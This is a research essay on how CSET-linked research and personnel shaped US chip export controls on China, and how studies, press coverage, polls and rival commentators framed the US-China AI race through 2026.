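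Agencies agreed that some controls were necessary, but the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy wanted stronger measures than the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, which would give the United States leverage in later negotiations over AI. The NSC replied that Xi was already trying to replace foreign chips, so continued sales would only help the PLA in the meantime. Both sides could have quoted CSET's 2020 papers, which described dependence as an advantage and controls on chipmaking tools as the way to preserve it.

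Biden sided with the NSC but asked his staff to "use a scalpel" on exports. Four people told The Wire China that he instructed them to "go for the jugular" in the wider economic and technological competition with China. In the summer of 2022, Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. China held large military exercises after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August. One official told Carnegie that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it would need licenses to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

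According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and OSTP, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. This fits the other accounts, except that Carnegie says the NSC's technology staff did the main work, with help from OSTP and the Pentagon. Matheny's role in both White House offices probably explains the difference. Transformer's summary wrongly lists among the October 2022 restrictions model weights (a trained model's parameters), which the government first tried to control in January 2025.

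Carnegie writes that Biden officials considered technology restrictions essential to winning a race to AGI. For this it cites a White House summary of a Biden–Xi meeting and a consulting firm's explanation of AGI, neither of which shows what officials thought. Transformer says officials became more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first controls. A race to AGI therefore explains the later controls better than the first ones. There is stronger evidence that officials believed in a broader race. Carnegie's interviews with former White House officials support its statement that they thought losing the technological competition would be disastrous.

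### Whether CSET's ideas explain the rules

American chip restrictions on China began before any CSET alumni held office in the Biden administration. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American technology. Suppliers avoided the restriction by arguing that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales.

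CSET opened in 2019, so it did not originate the idea of using chips against China. The precedents make it likely that any administration in 2021 would have kept some restrictions, but they do not explain why the Biden administration went from restricting named companies to restricting a whole country's access to chips based on their performance. CSET and the commission had spent two years studying which technologies to control and whether China could replace them.

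The influence of CSET's research is hard to separate from the influence of the people the administration hired. According to Carnegie, many of Biden's technology advisers developed their thinking at institutes such as CSET, and a core group arrived convinced that restrictions were necessary. Sullivan backed them from the start. He may have already wanted controls and picked people who knew how to design them. In that case, CSET mainly gave those experts time to prepare and a public record that made them obvious choices for the jobs.

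The differences between the papers and the rules suggest that the officials did not simply carry out a plan written at CSET. They changed their minds about how large a lead the United States needed and about selling advanced chips, partly because of what they learned in office. Carnegie mentions their informal contacts with leading AI laboratories, which would have given them direct information about the value of computing power.

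The Pentagon was an important ally because it feared that the PLA was catching up, and it could have reached that view without CSET's procurement studies. Pressure from Congress is a weaker explanation for the first export controls, because officials developed them in relative secrecy and the best evidence of that pressure comes from afterward. In 2023 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a review criticizing BIS for putting companies' interests ahead of national security. Such pressure helps explain why the controls kept growing.

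The companies most affected by the controls did not ask for them, and chip companies opposed them. One NSC official told Carnegie that firms such as Nvidia ran a "scorched-earth campaign" against the rules. Carnegie and The Wire China disagree about toolmakers. Carnegie says they were generally more supportive because they sold less in China. The Wire China, which gives names and details, says the three largest American toolmakers hired a prominent lobbyist and flooded Congress with letters. One of its sources thought the toolmakers had cooperated just enough to win milder rules.

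Several of these causes probably contributed. Trump's actions provided the legal method, and growing rivalry created the demand. CSET and the commission supplied a detailed case for going further, along with several of the people who argued for it inside the government. Without CSET and the commission, controls would probably have come later or covered less, but nobody can say by how much.

Davis instead argues that the alumni bet on the wrong part of Buchanan's triad. He contends that DeepSeek's R1 showed that better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and that the controls pushed Chinese researchers to look for such algorithms. The shift of Chinese research toward methods that save computing power gives some support to the second claim. But DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip that the first rules allowed, so its success is partly evidence of a gap in those rules. Davis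 also acknowledges that views within CSET differed. In December 2024, CSET analyst Jack Corrigan warned that concentrating on very large models could leave the United States "exposed to technological surprise".

### The controls under the second Trump administration

The Biden administration kept adding export controls until its last days. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and extended American controls to foreign-made chipmaking tools, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

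In February 2025 Davis complained that CSET's alumni had survived the change of president and were "there to stay". By September The Wire China was reporting that the NSC had lost most of its technology expertise and that many specialists had left BIS. One former official compared this to running a nonproliferation program "with no physicists". Some of the people who had designed the controls were now criticizing the government from outside. In August 2025 McGuire co-wrote a Washington Post article calling Trump's reversal on AI chips a historic blunder.

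That reversal let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the same administration had banned earlier, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By April, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reported that the old bipartisan agreement on chip restrictions had become a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry.

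Permission to sell did not lead to many sales at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

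Beijing was also holding the chips back because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost only $4,000, far too little for an H200, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter.

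On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company had removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before. He had been the loudest advocate of selling to China. Trump had never agreed to Nvidia's request to export its more advanced Blackwell chips.

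The government was also tightening its controls on Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centers in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention renting. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power.

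National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule formally cancels Biden's AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

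BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Under Biden, the Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of strict controls. The law firm WilmerHale read the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also raises doubts about the rule's legal basis. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to let it regulate such services. BIS now says the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which would mean companies have been breaking the law for three years.

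## How findings reached Congress and the press, and how race perceptions are measured

CSET's chip research entered the government along with some of the people who wrote it. Most other research on Chinese AI reached Washington through news stories and testimony. Journalists and commissioners picked a few sentences from long reports, and their choices affected whether a finding sounded reassuring or alarming.

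### From report to headline

The four reports in this table cover China's AI potential, research spending and military contracts, and American investment in Chinese companies. Officials often read reports without citing them, so "none found" does not mean that nobody in government used the report.

| Report | Main finding | Press headline | Official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) | China had about half of America's AI potential | Axios: "Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says" | Ding testified to a congressional commission in June 2019 |
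| *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019) | A few billion dollars a year, not tens of billions | The Next Web: "Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant" | None found |
| *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) | AI made up 1.9 percent of public military contract awards | The Record: "China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat" | None found |
| *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023) | Americans joined 17 percent of deals, and their investment was "limited" | Fox News: American firms "pumping billions" into China's AI sector | A co-author testified to the same commission in February 2024 |

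These headlines distort in both directions. Axios made Chinese AI sound worse than Ding had shown. The Record's headline omitted the small share of contracts, and Fox News's omitted the word "limited". Four reports are too few to establish a general bias, but each headline is simpler and more definite than the research.

CSET is partly responsible for The Record's headline, because the phrase came from CSET's executive summary. The article itself gave CSET's estimate that the Chinese military spends at most $2.7 billion a year on AI. It also reported that nobody had substantiated the $70 billion figure in General Jamieson's 2018 speech, and that the speech had stoked fears that the United States was lagging in an arms race. The article's comparison of the two figures is loose, since the first covers only the military and the second was a forecast of all Chinese spending on AI. Still, people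 who read only the headline came away with a more alarming impression than those who read the whole article and saw the lower estimate.

The press covered findings that lowered estimates, including Ding's index and the 2019 spending paper. But almost two years after that paper came out, The Record wrote that the $70 billion figure had circulated in Washington for years, so the correction had not reached everyone who knew the original number. Finding out whether journalists quoted the lower estimates as often as the higher ones would require counting mentions of each over the same period.

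### The June 2019 hearing

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report. On 7 June 2019 it held a hearing on China's pursuit of AI, new materials and new energy. The agenda in the commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) lists Ding and Toner on the opening panel, "U.S.-China Competition in Artificial Intelligence". Open Philanthropy had funded both of their institutes.

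The commissioners saw China as a rival before either witness testified. In *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland*, Cleveland (2019) said that China's efforts to link civilian industry with its armed forces posed "a new strategic threat".

Ding told the commission that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI technology, according to CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*. He credited China with more success in adopting business applications and the United States with an advantage in the field's foundations. He also counted patents for military hardware and components whose abstracts mentioned autonomous or unmanned systems, and found that the United States had accumulated seven times as many as China between 2003 and 2015. Air Force Times headlined its 2019 report *Will China leapfrog the US in AI on the back of commercial technology?*

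Ding acknowledged that militaries don't patent all their hardware. A cumulative count is also slow to show that a rival is catching up. If China had filed nothing for the first ten of those thirteen years and then matched the American rate for the last three, the United States would still have had more than four times as many patents. The sevenfold lead is therefore good evidence about the past but weak evidence about the trend.

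Toner spent much of her testimony on the harm that overreacting could do. According to CSET's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*, she said AI was not a typical dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses), its research was unusually open and collaborative, and restrictions could hurt the United States unless they were highly targeted. She also recommended using immigration policy to attract talent.

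Elsa Kania testified at the same hearing about Chinese intentions. Her statement, CNAS's *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes a PLA that wants to surpass the American armed forces. This is compatible with Ding's more reassuring assessment of China's capabilities, since a military can want to overtake a rival that is still well ahead.

CSET titled its summary of the hearing *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*. The title fairly describes Toner's advice on immigration and technical standards, but it presents her testimony as help in a competition and makes her warning about the downsides of restrictions less prominent.

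### From testimony to recommendations

The commission published its annual report that November. TechNode (2019) quoted its warning that Chinese uses of AI "could undermine US economic leadership and provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare". TechNode itself noted that China's chip industry was largely inferior and that the country had less talent than the United States. The warning is consistent with what Ding said about business applications and what Kania said about the PLA, though it describes only what could happen. But anyone who read only the quotation would not have learned that a witness had told the commission the United States was ahead.

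Ding returned to the commission in February 2023. According to the commission's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023), his ChinAI newsletter had more than 12,000 subscribers, including leading policymakers. The newsletter gave him a route into government that did not depend on journalists, though nobody has published how many subscribers were officials. Ngor Luong testified on outbound investment a year after Ding's appearance.

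In 2024 the commission recommended an American program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, which goes far beyond the known positions of Ding, Toner and Luong. The Manhattan Project was a secret crash program, begun out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Toner had emphasized the value of open research, and Ding had said that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. Ding's later argument about diffusion also gives little support to a crash program.

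The recommendation has more in common with ideas that spread in Washington after ChatGPT's release. Transformer lists three: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, a crash program makes sense even for a country already ahead, but the case is much weaker if any of them is false.

CSET may still have contributed indirectly. Its alumni were among the officials who worried about AGI, and its staff published on Chinese interest in it. But CSET did not publish its fullest argument that China was seeking general AI until January 2025, after the commission had made its recommendation. The commission also heard many other witnesses between 2019 and 2024. On the available evidence, the researchers' testimony did not lead to the recommendation.

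### How often the press describes AI as a race

CSET's *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI that appeared between 2012 and 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The researchers looked for the "competition frame", their term for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. The wording could range from "arms race" and "Sputnik moment" to "battle for talent".

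They then classified each use of the frame by whether the writer meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticize the idea of a race. Most uses were explanations, though the share of the other two was growing. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

The number of articles with the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. In 2018, Ding, Toner and Zwetsloot pointed out a jump in Google results for "AI arms race". The total number of articles about AI was also growing, so a rising count doesn't show that writers had become more likely to describe AI as a race.

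In *Contending Frames*, a follow-up covering many more sources, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
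| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was the most common of the four, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. But about 97 percent of the articles that mentioned AI used none of the four. The competition frame's share of AI articles was about the same in 2020 as over the whole period (1.4 percent), so its large number of uses in 2020 came mainly from the growth of AI coverage.

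Imbrie and colleagues suggested that a hardening of foreign policy writing between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged general news outlets to see AI as a competition. The main evidence for this is the timing.

Their counts also include a lot of ordinary business rivalry, because the researchers identified the frame by searching for words such as "battle", "competition" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. A company's claim to be beating its rivals can therefore count the same as a senator's warning about China. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses of the frame, or 30 percent. The data stop in 2020, before the NSCAI's final report, the chip export controls and ChatGPT, so neither study covers the years when race talk had its greatest effect on policy.

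### The 2018 survey of Americans

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured public opinion directly through a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm YouGov. Both worked with GovAI, and Good Ventures was one of two funders. The survey is a useful baseline because, at the time, CSET did not exist and Ding's index was only three months old.

Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each person to rate either the United States or China on AI research and development, compared with other industrialized countries. Forty-six percent of those assigned the United States rated it above average or best in the world, compared with 53 percent of those assigned China. On a scale from 0 to 3, the averages were 1.66 for the United States and 1.74 for China, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance.

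Respondents didn't compare the two countries directly, so the survey doesn't show how many thought China was ahead. About a quarter of the answers were "I don't know". Zhang and Dafoe thought media stories about China catching up might explain the result. They cited Ding's index as evidence against those stories, and warned that exaggerating China's ability could increase tension between the two countries.

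In 2018, respondents also judged how likely 13 problems were to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. On average, they gave a US–China AI arms race a 60 percent likelihood. They rated some other AI problems as more likely, including AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, at 69 percent.

### The arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether messages about an arms race change people's views. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read one of three short texts:

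- The "nationalism" text argued that the United States should invest more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The "war risks" text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The "common humanity" text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on managing AI for the good of the world.

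They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The table shows average scores from their response data on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), excluding people who answered "I don't know".

| Text | People | Agree | Disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence only | 510 | 49% | 14% | 0.62 |
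| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | 0.54 |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 0.61 |

Only the war-risks text had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement by 27 percent, but the share who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The 27 percent is almost certainly the relative fall in the average score, which is 27 percent when "don't know" answers are replaced with the average of all respondents and 31 percent when they are left out.

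The result is also fragile. The common-humanity text contained the same warning about accidents and had no effect, so the warning alone can't explain the war-risks text's effect. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three texts against the control group on two questions. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about a quarter.

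They also asked whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. In the control group, 48.5 percent agreed, compared with 50.3 percent of people who had read the war-risks text. Many people favored both cooperation and more military investment, and the answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how people react when they first encounter the idea. Still, the messages meant to raise support for racing did no better than those meant to lower it. If short warnings barely move the public, Open Philanthropy's hope of drawing attention to accidents and arms races probably required longer contact with policymakers. Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and MIT Technology Review covered the survey, according to the web page for Zhang and Dafoe's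 report.

### Newer polls

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 U.S. adults. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Chatbot users were as likely as non-users to say China was ahead.

The best American language models were still several months ahead of the best Chinese ones at that time, so the most common answer was wrong about chatbots. Some people may have been thinking of, say, robots or the number of engineers, where China has a stronger claim. Pew's question and the one from 2018 are too different to show how opinion changed. But eight years of research finding that the United States led in most respects had not made that the common view.

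Thinking that China is ahead also doesn't seem to make people want to race. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead (43 to 30 percent) but much less likely to call U.S. leadership extremely or very important (34 to 54 percent). The same was true of women compared with men. Among all adults, 43 percent called U.S. leadership extremely or very important, and 34 percent called it somewhat important.

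Poll results on the AI race depend heavily on how the question is worded. The title of RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests strong public support for competing. But Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation of AI even if it might cost the United States its lead. Both results can be right, because people can value leadership and still value safety more. RAND also noted that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025, so many Americans who want their country to lead are evidently willing to use a Chinese product.

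### Race language in government

RAND notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan presents the race as a fact and dominance as the goal, a stronger claim than any made in the studies of China's AI capabilities, which mostly tried to establish how far apart the two countries were.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects other examples from that year. In March, OpenAI warned the officials preparing the Action Plan about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google told them that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May, a Senate committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The same month, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing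 to China, but the ban did not become law.

Abiri, a law professor who teaches at Peking University, argues that governments use the race as an excuse to drop safety rules. He chose his examples to support that argument and did not count how often people use race language. His examples show that powerful people in Congress, the White House and industry talked about a race in 2025, but not that they did so more often than in 2019. A good test would apply CSET's method to congressional hearing records and measure race language as a share of all AI discussion each year. A simple count would rise even if that share stayed the same, because Congress now discusses AI much more.

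Such a count would still measure what officials say, which may differ from what they believe. A senator may talk about a race to help pass a bill. Interviews with former officials come closer to their beliefs, but those officials were recalling their reasoning years later, after the export controls had become controversial.

No known study surveyed officials' views of Chinese AI both before and after they read the research. Zhang and Dafoe recommended a similar study of the public, to test the effect of accurate information about American and Chinese AI on people's opinions. Researchers could run this kind of test on congressional staff by briefing half of them on a CSET report immediately and the other half a month later, and surveying both groups in between.

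## Rival accounts of whether the research inflated or tempered the race

No one has directly tested how the research changed officials' minds, so writers have judged its effect from job histories, dates, lobbying and the papers themselves. Their conclusions are nearly opposite. A contributor to the socialist magazine Jacobin blames effective altruists for hostility toward China, while a conservative policy advocate accuses them of wanting China to win. Some scholars attribute the idea of a race mainly to technology companies. CSET's defenders say its work mostly corrected exaggerated fears.

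### Davis and the chip controls

Jacob Davis focuses mainly on longtermists, people who consider improving the far future a key moral priority, many of whom are effective altruists. He argues that they feared what authoritarian governments might do with advanced AI and quietly pressed the White House to hold China back. He thinks this led to the October 2022 chip controls, although many commentators had attributed them to protectionists and conventional opponents of China. He made this argument in two Jacobin articles, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) and *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, and returned to it in his 2025 essay on DeepSeek.

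His evidence is a public record of advocacy. In February 2020 Carrick Flynn, a longtermist who had worked at GovAI, wrote a CSET brief recommending tighter export controls on chips. That September Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support controls on chipmaking equipment, and Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, joined CSET in February 2022 and praised the new rules before Congress a year later.

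This record shows that people at CSET wanted controls and that some of them were well placed to help write them. It does not show that they decided the policy, and Davis was careful not to say they did. In 2023 he wrote that if longtermists did not directly produce the controls, the policy at least had their "enthusiastic approval", which is a much weaker claim. He also dated the NSCAI's goal of staying two generations ahead in chips to 2019, but it appeared in the commission's final report of March 2021, nineteen months before the rules rather than three years.

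His larger claim, that the network raised hostility toward China in general, assumes that officials would have been friendlier without it. He does not establish this, and the first Trump administration had already blacklisted Huawei and SMIC.

Davis also raises a question of accountability that applies whoever wrote the rules. When DeepSeek's success cast doubt on the value of computing power, Nvidia's share price fell from $144 to $118 between 23 and 27 January 2025. Investors who had bet on chips lost money at once, while the advisers who had made a similar bet kept their jobs, and few voters knew their names. This is a fair complaint about unelected experts, although an elected president had appointed or hired them. It soon applied to fewer people, since most of the NSC's technology specialists were gone by September.

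### Ó hÉigeartaigh and the technology companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives American companies the central role. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

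In April 2026 he and three co-authors, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, developed the argument in an unpublished paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. Transformer drew on the paper for much of its article on Silicon Valley and the AI race. The paper's evidence falls into three groups.

- Companies that want lighter rules invoke China. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and connect it to every policy proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
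- Contractors that sell to the armed forces do the same. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- Investors can profit from the story directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. He then started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centers.

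Other critics of the industry agree. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies and national security officials using the race to resist antitrust and privacy laws and to win more state support. By August 2026 Jacobin, which had published Davis, was also blaming companies. Its article *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* calls the race story a convenient shield for an industry facing a bipartisan backlash, and reports that Aschenbrenner's $45 billion fund had collapsed. The magazine's two explanations are compatible, because Davis was explaining export controls and the later article was explaining resistance to regulation.

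This account shows who gains from race talk, but companies can exploit a belief they did not create. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is true, fear of China was already politically useful before the lobbyists arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "US-associated actors" covers officials, academics and think tanks as well as companies.

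The companies don't want the same policy either. Nvidia calls chip controls misguided, while Anthropic supports them. Abiri notes that Anthropic also mentioned Chinese competition in its comments on the Action Plan.

Transformer discloses that it has the same main funder as CSET, and its editor, Hashim, co-wrote the paper. Transformer therefore has an interest in describing philanthropy's role as secondary, but it also reports facts that embarrass Open Philanthropy. The foundation funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

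These links make it hard to separate the companies from the philanthropists. If OpenAI promoted the race story, the foundation had helped fund one of the story's promoters, though the grant does not show that the foundation wanted that result.

### How effective altruists judge their own record

The clearest defense of CSET comes from online arguments among effective altruists. After the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, some asked whether their movement was partly to blame. One participant recalled CSET as "very anti-escalatory towards China" and said it had done substantial early research to debunk hawkish claims. On this view, effective altruists supported the work partly because they thought false fears made an arms race more likely.

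The early record bears this out, particularly CSET's 2019 spending paper and Toner's testimony that year.

Another participant replied that the chip controls were a central example of hawkishness, because everything he had read in their favor was about beating China in AI. The defender partly agreed, calling the controls ambiguous because they set China back without directly speeding up American AI. A third person looked for effective altruist organizations among the commission's witnesses, found only CSET, and thought neither of its two testimonies clearly favored or opposed an arms race.

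They also disagreed about the movement as a whole. One had heard rumors that many policy specialists close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but thought this only about as likely as not. Others thought that most effective altruists opposed arms races and that the hard-liners worked mainly in government and AI companies. Several suggested that people changed their views after moving to Washington, where anyone who called AI extremely powerful but saw no need to beat China to it would struggle to be heard. Another remembered that arguments for beating China had been more common in the movement a few years earlier, just before ChatGPT's release.

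These memories and rumors can't show how common any view was, but they are some evidence against the idea that a single movement had a single China policy.

An earlier forum thread, *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, is better evidence about the controls. A commenter there rejected much of Davis's 2023 article, arguing that the controls could not have caused a worldwide shortage because China had perhaps 10 percent or less of the chip market and most chip factories were running well below capacity. The commenter also objected that Davis blamed the controls for both a shortage and a glut, but agreed that CSET was a major contributor to the controls and was concerned about the rise in tensions. A critic of Davis had little reason to concede either point, though the concession may rest on public information rather than inside knowledge.

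Much of that thread was about Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's chairman, whom Davis had treated as a longtermist. The commenter answered that Schmidt had never endorsed the philosophy and saw AI as a dangerous technology that America should develop before its rivals. Someone else called this an evasion, because organizations with longtermist roots kept turning into competitors in the AI race. Both had a point, since sharing a worry about AI doesn't make someone a longtermist, but it is reasonable to hold a movement responsible for what its projects become.

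In August 2023 an effective altruist complained to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, about a newsletter that said China had tried to keep its access to chips by smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. He objected that no single body had done all three. Someone replied, agreeing that such shorthand hides disagreement inside China but pointing out that governments influence the chip industry through subsidies and export controls. Wording like this could give readers the impression of two countries acting as single players, even in a newsletter meant to warn about AI risk.

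### The charge that effective altruists want China to win

James Erwin of the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform makes the opposite accusation to Davis's. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, he compares effective altruists to hippies who thought unilateral nuclear disarmament would bring peace with the Soviet Union. He says the movement's donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and policy fellows, and that one fellow devised Senator Richard Blumenthal's plan to license AI developers. He expects such rules to burden American companies while Chinese ones advance with state support.

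This is partly right. The foundation did fund fellows in Congress, and safety rules could slow American developers, which matters more now that their lead is shorter than it was in 2023.

Erwin's title, however, is about what effective altruists want, and he cites no statement by any of them that China should win. The nearest thing is the movement's principle that helping all of humanity matters more than helping one's own neighbors, but someone who holds it can still think a Chinese victory would be bad for humanity. He also leaves out the chip controls, which people from the same network supported to keep China behind.

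Davis and Erwin are describing the same movement. Davis infers hostility from its support for restrictions on China, while Erwin infers surrender from its support for restrictions on American companies. Neither explains why the same people might favor both kinds of restriction.

### Whether the belief came before the research

Talk of an AI race predates CSET, though CSET may have amplified it. Before CSET opened, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that such rhetoric was increasingly common and warned that it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

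The 2018 paper also complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's later account, because he and Cave thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions and companies' competition for a limited pool of researchers. Some of the belief in a race therefore had a basis in events, whoever later promoted it.

The belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain permanent dominance has a different history. It spread among policymakers only after ChatGPT, but Nick Bostrom had discussed it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded.

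For this narrower belief, the ideas did come before Washington's interest, and people close to the donors had helped develop them. Most of those thinkers meant the ideas as a warning. Bostrom's book is best known for the danger that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. But a reader who accepts the part about dominance and ignores the part about control has an argument for racing. One participant in the 2024 discussion made this point about a popular blog post, which asked whether readers would prefer that OpenAI, Facebook or China build superintelligence first. A policymaker could easily read it and agree with the commission.

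### Whether the publications leaned one way

The following works are among the best known, and the labels are judgments about their main message.

| Publication | Estimate of China's strength | What the authors did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's index, 2018 | Lower | Argued against zero-sum thinking |
| Public research spending, 2019 | Lower | Corrected the $70 billion figure |
| Khan and Flynn on chips, 2020 | Lower | Proposed limits on chipmaking tools |
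| STEM doctorates, 2021 | Higher | Warned of long-term harm to American security |
| Military contracts, 2021 | Mixed | Judged military AI spending "on par" with America's |
| *Foreign Affairs* essay on language models, 2023 | Lower | Argued for regulating American AI |
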